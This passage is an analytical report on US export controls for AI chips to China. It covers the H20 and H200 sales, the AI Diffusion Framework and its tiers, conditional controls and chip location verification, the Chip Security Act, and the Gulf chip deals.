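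On 8 December 2025 President Trump went much further, saying that the United States would allow sales of the H200, Nvidia's second-best AI chip, and collect 25 per cent of the proceeds, according to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). Fist had published his objections a day earlier, with Saif Khan, Tao Burga and Georgia Adamson, in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* examines the effects of exporting different quantities of H200s, extending the H20 paper's point about numbers. According to the paper, the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20. IFP warned that with enough H200s, Chinese laboratories could build supercomputers that perform about as well as the best American ones for roughly 50 per cent more money.

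In January 2026 BIS began to consider H200 applications case by case, subject to security conditions. The next day Trump put a 25 per cent import tariff on the H200 and AMD's MI325X. CNAS (2026) explained that the tariff was in effect an export fee. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and under the arrangement the chips enter the United States, where the tariff is due, before going to China.

The policy also capped the total, which IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* estimated at 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, rising at first by 150,000 a quarter as Nvidia and AMD sold more chips to American customers. IAPS compared the cap with about two years of Chinese chip production. The IFP estimates it used range from 227,400 to 606,400 chips of the H200's generation a year, so the cap could represent one and a half to four years of output.

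### How many H200s arrived

From December 2025 to May 2026, the Commerce Department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that exporters had asked to ship. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported the figures, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged military backing. If most of the approved chips were H200s, they had roughly four times the processing power of the H20 order that Fist had wanted to stop.

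Few H200s reached the mainland, because Beijing would not let them in. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came only in August 2026. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Erich Grunewald, Fist's co-author on smuggling, estimated in November that about 40,000 H200s had entered since sales became legal (Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Another 600,000 or so were in storage in Hong Kong. Because those chips are sitting unused, the paper's argument about wasted manufacturing capacity is stronger than it was in 2025, when the likely buyers were going to use the chips.

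On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping its licensed Hopper products to China and had no current plans for more, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason for the halt. Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H20 and the H200, and Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of the licensed products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Six days after Kress's announcement, Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, following what the company called input from "senior levels" of the US government (The New Indian Express' *Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO after US government input* (2026)). By 2 December he was again defending licensed sales, which US law still permits, so the halt may not last.

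### Dependence, deployment and Huawei

Supporters expect the sales to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and to take customers from Huawei. Huang shares ITIF's view that restrictions give Huawei a protected market, as EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reported.

The first year of H200 sales has weakened this argument. Beijing protected Huawei's market itself by refusing American chips while Washington was licensing them. Within days of the announcement, David Sacks, the White House adviser who had backed the policy, said China was "rejecting our chips" and signalled doubt that the strategy would work (Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025)). In *Back to the Future*, written when H20 sales resumed, Rhodium Group had already judged that the hope of keeping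 China dependent on American chips was at odds with Beijing's drive for self-reliance. It also held that the October 2022 controls had greatly accelerated that drive, which supports critics of the controls. After those controls and a further cutoff in April 2025, Beijing has good reason to distrust new offers of American chips.

Leicht's *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* made a different argument, which does not depend on Beijing's cooperation. He called the H20 a chip for deploying models and argued that a country with nothing else could not build a competitive frontier model. American policy had aimed to stop China from developing frontier AI while leaving its wider economic growth alone, so Beijing would take a ban on inference chips as a sign that the aim had changed. Fist has to reply that inference is now part of development, and he has the stronger argument on that point. A million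 H20s with a fast interconnect are also more useful for training than the performance of a single H20 suggests. But Leicht is right that a ban would also restrict ordinary commercial use, since the same chips run models for customers.

The remaining question is whether Huawei could fill the gap. Trump approved the H200 after concluding that Huawei already offered AI systems of comparable performance, a person familiar with the discussions told Bloomberg (*Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains*, 2025). Huawei can match a stronger machine by linking more of its weaker chips, but it has few chips to spare, so it may offer comparable systems without being able to supply enough of them.

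*The H20 Problem* put Huawei's newest chip of early 2025, the 910C, at about 60 per cent of the H100's inference speed, or half the H20's. Huawei had obtained more than two million silicon dies for the 910C from TSMC through shell companies. Each 910C takes two dies, and about a quarter of the finished chips fail, so two million dies yield some 750,000 working chips. The paper rounded this to a million. Both figures are smaller than the number of H20s in the single order from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and Chinese factories could not yet make good replacements in large numbers. Huawei does not plan to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027.

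Limited output is a strong reply for the next few years but a weaker one after that. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, modelled the ratio of US computing power to that of Chinese companies in 2030 under two policies. The lenient policy lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large US cloud providers, while the strict one closes off rental and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

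| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 17 times | 5 times |

For any given rate of Chinese production, strict controls leave the United States further ahead. Supporters of sales would answer that controls push China to produce more. Even if they are entirely right, lenient controls would only match strict ones by 2030, when Rhodium estimates a fivefold US lead under either strict controls with fast Chinese growth or lenient controls with slow growth. Before then, the lead is larger under strict controls, at 12 times in 2027 compared with a peak of 7 times under the lenient policy. Rhodium's model combines chip sales with rental and smuggling, so it cannot isolate the effect of the H200.

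How much that early lead matters depends on how fast AI improves in the meantime. Rhodium traces the dispute to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and many supporters of controls think this could soon give the leading country a decisive advantage, which would make the gap in 2027 far more important than the gap in 2030. Huang expects it to be one more step in ordinary progress, which would leave time for Huawei's growth to matter.

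## The AI Diffusion Framework, its withdrawal and chip sales to other countries

Smugglers usually take chips to China through other countries, so the US government also has to decide how many chips those countries may buy. Until 2025 it decided hard cases one at a time. The October 2023 rule extended licensing to the Gulf states, and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, then spent months negotiating for Nvidia chips. It agreed to sell its stakes in Chinese companies, remove its Huawei equipment and work with Microsoft. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025), US officials considered the deal a success but thought the process too slow to repeat country by country. On 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration issued a general rule instead, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion.

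### The three tiers

Under the framework, eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy American AI chips almost without limit. China and other adversaries remained barred from buying them. The framework placed most of the world, including India and almost two dozen NATO members, in a middle tier. Each middle-tier country could import computing power equal to roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, or twice that if its government reached an agreement with Washington.

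Companies could exceed the national limit by becoming validated end users, which are data centre operators that BIS approves in advance. A company from the United States or one of the eighteen allies could apply for "universal" status and then build in most countries without further licences. It had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States and could place at most a quarter outside the top tier, with at most 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. A company from the middle tier could apply for "national" status, which covered its own country.

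The framework also restricted the export of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. These limits applied only to closed models above a threshold that no model had reached in January 2025. Models with freely available weights were exempt, and the threshold would rise as those exempt models improved.

### A data centre in Malaysia

Malaysia was in the middle tier, so a Malaysian company that wanted 20,000 H100s for a new data centre in early 2025 would have had four ways to get them.

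| Route | Limit | What it would have meant |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | 1,700 H100s per company per year, with no licence | Almost twelve years to collect 20,000 |
| Ordinary licence | Malaysia's 50,000 chips through 2027 | 40 per cent of the country's allowance |
| National validated end user | Much higher, and separate from the country's allowance | Security commitments, on-site inspections, human rights assurances and proof that the chips stay in Malaysia |
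| An American cloud company builds the data centre | 7 per cent of that company's computing power | The company needs the equivalent of about 286,000 H100s worldwide, at least half of them in the United States |

For a project of this size, the practical choice was between adopting American security standards and letting an American company own the chips. The framework was designed to create this choice, so that American cloud companies, and a few trusted local ones, would act as gatekeepers against diversion and against Chinese customers renting computing power.

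### Allies and substitutes

Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule, which Oracle called "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry". They stood to lose sales, but they also argued on strategic grounds that requiring American paperwork from buyers in most of the world would push them to Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent.

Biden officials had worried about this for a year and concluded that China had no chips to spare. Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data centre outside China with its own advanced AI chips, and Chinese companies were still smuggling and stockpiling Western ones. The rule also had supporters in both parties. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, jointly praised its approach. The House committee on competition with China urged the administration to go ahead.

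The defenders had the better argument on supply, because China was making few AI chips. But a government planning a data centre for the 2030s might reasonably ask whether it could rely on American permission for that long.

Allies can also resent their treatment under the framework even when they have no other supplier. Poland faced no chip restrictions before January 2025, and the framework put it in the same tier as Malaysia, a suspected smuggling hub. The Carnegie writers expected some diplomatic tension but pointed out that the limits would affect only the few countries able to build very large data centres. That is a fair reply to concerns about economic harm, but it does little to address a NATO government's objection to being ranked below South Korea. By July 2025, CNAS (2025) was reporting that the framework's limits had "sparked backlash from allies and partners".

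The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, so there was little time to test either side's predictions. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wanted controls that were "strict and simple", and the administration turned to promoting American AI exports. After the withdrawal, the Malaysian company could have bought its 20,000 chips without an American licence until November 2026, when BIS began requiring licences for chip sales to Malaysia and four other countries.

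### Conditional export controls

Fist's view of the framework as a whole must largely be inferred. In December 2024, a month before it appeared, he, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri published *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, which described chip controls as hard to target well and suggested that security features in the chips could help. The March 2025 action plan that he led for IFP mentions the framework mainly to criticise the small-order exception, which it calls a likely "weak link". It neither endorses nor rejects the tiers and national limits. Since the plan also warns that broad bans can hurt American companies, Fist probably accepted some limit on large sales to the middle tier but wanted to let buyers earn more access by using secure chips.

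The exception was flawed because it capped chip orders per company but not per country. A smuggler who set up 60 shell companies in Malaysia or Singapore could order 1,700 H100s for each and collect more than 100,000, as many as the largest data centres then under construction would hold.

The plan proposed conditional export controls as a remedy. When BIS discovers a problem such as large-scale smuggling, it normally tightens the rules for every chip above a given performance. Under a conditional control, it would exempt chips with features that make smuggling or misuse harder. In suspected smuggling hubs, for example, BIS would sharply reduce the number of chips a company could buy without a licence, but allow the full 1,700 for chips that can show which country they are in. Chip companies would then have a commercial reason to add the feature. IFP cited as a precedent a 2016 rule that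 exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it well enough. The large American cloud companies now meet that standard and advertise that they do.

Burga, who works with Fist at IFP, supplied the numbers in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. He would cut the basic allowance to 200 H100s a year in the suspected hubs. A smuggler who wanted 100,000 would then need 500 shell companies instead of about 60. The extra companies would add little to the smuggler's costs, since Burga says one can cost as little as a few thousand dollars, and 100,000 H100s were worth about $2.5 billion at his prices. Any benefit would come from the extra transactions, each of which gives a seller or an investigator another chance to notice something wrong.

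Conditional controls share some of the framework's diplomatic problem. Burga's list of suspected hubs includes India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand, along with countries already under the 2023 controls. His version only adds restrictions, so an Indian company buying ordinary chips would be worse off than under the framework. Poland, which is not on his list, would be no better off. Burga notes that BIS could instead use the same method to loosen limits on allies that buy secure chips, and that version would answer their complaint much better. He rules out selling to China on these terms because a determined government could defeat the security features.

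The plan also described possible future features that would be more intrusive than checking a chip's location. Chips could meter their own use, letting officials detect violations without seeing the customer's data. Companies could sell chips in fixed sets with slow outside connections, which would make it hard to join the sets into a large training cluster. With "offline licensing", a chip would need a renewable licence to keep working properly. IFP insisted that none of this should involve insecure "back doors" or "kill switches". Foreign customers may not see much difference between a kill switch and a licence that Washington can decline to renew, so the fear of driving them to Huawei applies more to offline licensing than to anything in the framework.

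### Location verification

A location check relies on a trusted "landmark" server in a known place. The server sends a signal to the chip, the chip answers using a secret key that proves its identity, and the server times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away:

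10 ms × 300 km/ms ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

If a chip responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the server, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. Mainland China is roughly 2,000 kilometres away at its nearest point, so the chip cannot be there. The chip is probably much closer than 1,500 kilometres, since real signals travel more slowly than light and rarely take a straight path. Response times to servers at several known locations narrow the area further.

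The method is harder to fool than GPS, whose signals are easy to fake and often do not get through data centre walls. A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains that a delay only widens the area where the chip could be, perhaps to the whole Earth, which raises suspicion.

The check cannot locate an unplugged chip, which sends no reply, so officials cannot tell whether it is in Shenzhen or broken and in storage. A smuggler who extracted a chip's key could also have a computer in Malaysia answer for it, although doing this for thousands of chips would be expensive. Fist told Congress in April 2025 that existing security features could already help track smuggled chips but were vulnerable to physical attack and to "side channels", such as electromagnetic signals that leak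 secrets. The check is also weak near borders, because moving a chip 100 kilometres from northern Vietnam into China might add less than a millisecond to its reply time.

Fist made a modest claim for location checks. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), he said that "BIS has no idea which chips they should be targeting" once the chips are overseas. Location checks would separate chips that had very likely not been smuggled from those worth investigating. That would be a real improvement for an agency with a handful of officers in Asia, even if many of the chips that didn't respond turned out to be broken.

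*The H20 Problem* quotes an IAPS estimate that a software-only location verification system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the top figure is close to what Fist and Grunewald estimated in 2023 for their random inspections, which would check only a sample of chips instead of every connected one. New servers may not be necessary, since developers have demonstrated the method on H100s using rented Google servers.

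The framework had already given companies a reason to adopt location verification. Applicants for national validated end user status had to be able to verify that their chips stayed in the approved country, and BIS listed timed replies as one way to do this. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress called this the only clear incentive of its kind and asked BIS to extend it to other export rules. A month later the administration withdrew the framework, which ended the incentive.

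### The Chip Security Act

Congress took up the idea that same month. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House version, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), six days later with co-sponsors from both parties. Cotton's bill would have required a location check on every controlled chip, which is simpler than a conditional control because it gives companies no choice. Burga considered a general requirement reasonable for location checks, which existing chips can support, but premature for features that still need years of research.

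The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, but the congressional action log reproduced in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* records a vote of 42 to 0, as does *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*, from Bill Huizenga's office. The recorded count is more likely to be right. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expected the bill to require ten more BIS employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

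By then the bill was weaker. It let the Commerce Department choose location signals, on-site audits or other mechanisms, and gave it a year to impose them instead of the original 180 days. Rehman (2026) pointed out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which a smuggler could prepare for if they followed a schedule. Rehman has no legal training, but the criticism is sound. Fist and Grunewald's 2023 scheme relied on random selection and short notice for the same reason.

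One of the chip industry's two objections to the tracking requirement was feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor and former physicist, said that Nvidia staff had told him privately, "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation and had put nothing in writing. However, it had publicly acknowledged in 2025 that its chips could report limited location data, which makes Foster's account plausible.

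The worry about trust is more serious. After the bill appeared, Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia replied that the chips had no kill switches or back doors. A timed reply needs neither and reveals nothing about a customer's data. Buyers may still distrust it, and Huawei's salesmen would have a strong incentive to encourage that distrust.

In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, from Senator Banks's office, reported that senators planned to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress almost always passes. Negotiations were still under way in mid-November, and the final text was due in December.

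### The Gulf deals

The Trump administration announced large chip deals in the Gulf in the month it withdrew the framework. Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, was to receive 18,000 of Nvidia's new Blackwell chips, according to Fortune's *Nvidia-Humain deal puts Saudi Arabia at ‘the front of the line’* (2025). By number of chips, that would have fitted within the framework's national limit. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* described a far larger agreement with the United Arab Emirates, which included a five-gigawatt data centre campus and a quota of 500,000 top Nvidia chips a year, of which G42 would keep a fifth. The annual quota was ten times the total the framework would have allowed the country through 2027 without validated end users. G42's share of 100,000 chips would alone have used up the doubled limit in a year.

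Fist discussed the deals on TBPN in mid-May. According to the automated summary, TBPN Digest's *Tim Fist on the Nvidia-China H20 chip saga, Middle East AI deals* (2025), he cautiously supported them because they would keep early and wealthy buyers on American technology. He thought the administration was in a good position to negotiate separate agreements with real safeguards, but it had published too little to show whether it was doing so. The action plan also treats access to American chips as something buyers can earn by accepting conditions.

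He was concerned about what would happen after delivery. Buyers might resell chips to China, or rent them to Chinese customers from data centres in the Gulf. He also questioned whether G42 had really cut its ties to China. G42 had reportedly given up its Chinese holdings, as the US government required after Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company, but it moved them to Lunate, a fund ultimately controlled by the same sovereign wealth fund. If that account is right, the months of bargaining that Biden officials had regarded as a success left control of the holdings unchanged.

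Location checks would help with resale, since a chip moved out of Abu Dhabi would fail them, but not with rental, since a chip rented to a Chinese company stays where it is and still passes. The November 2026 rule covers large rentals of that kind, but with G42, sellers would also have to trace who controls the data centre's owner. US officials had already found that difficult when negotiating directly with the company.
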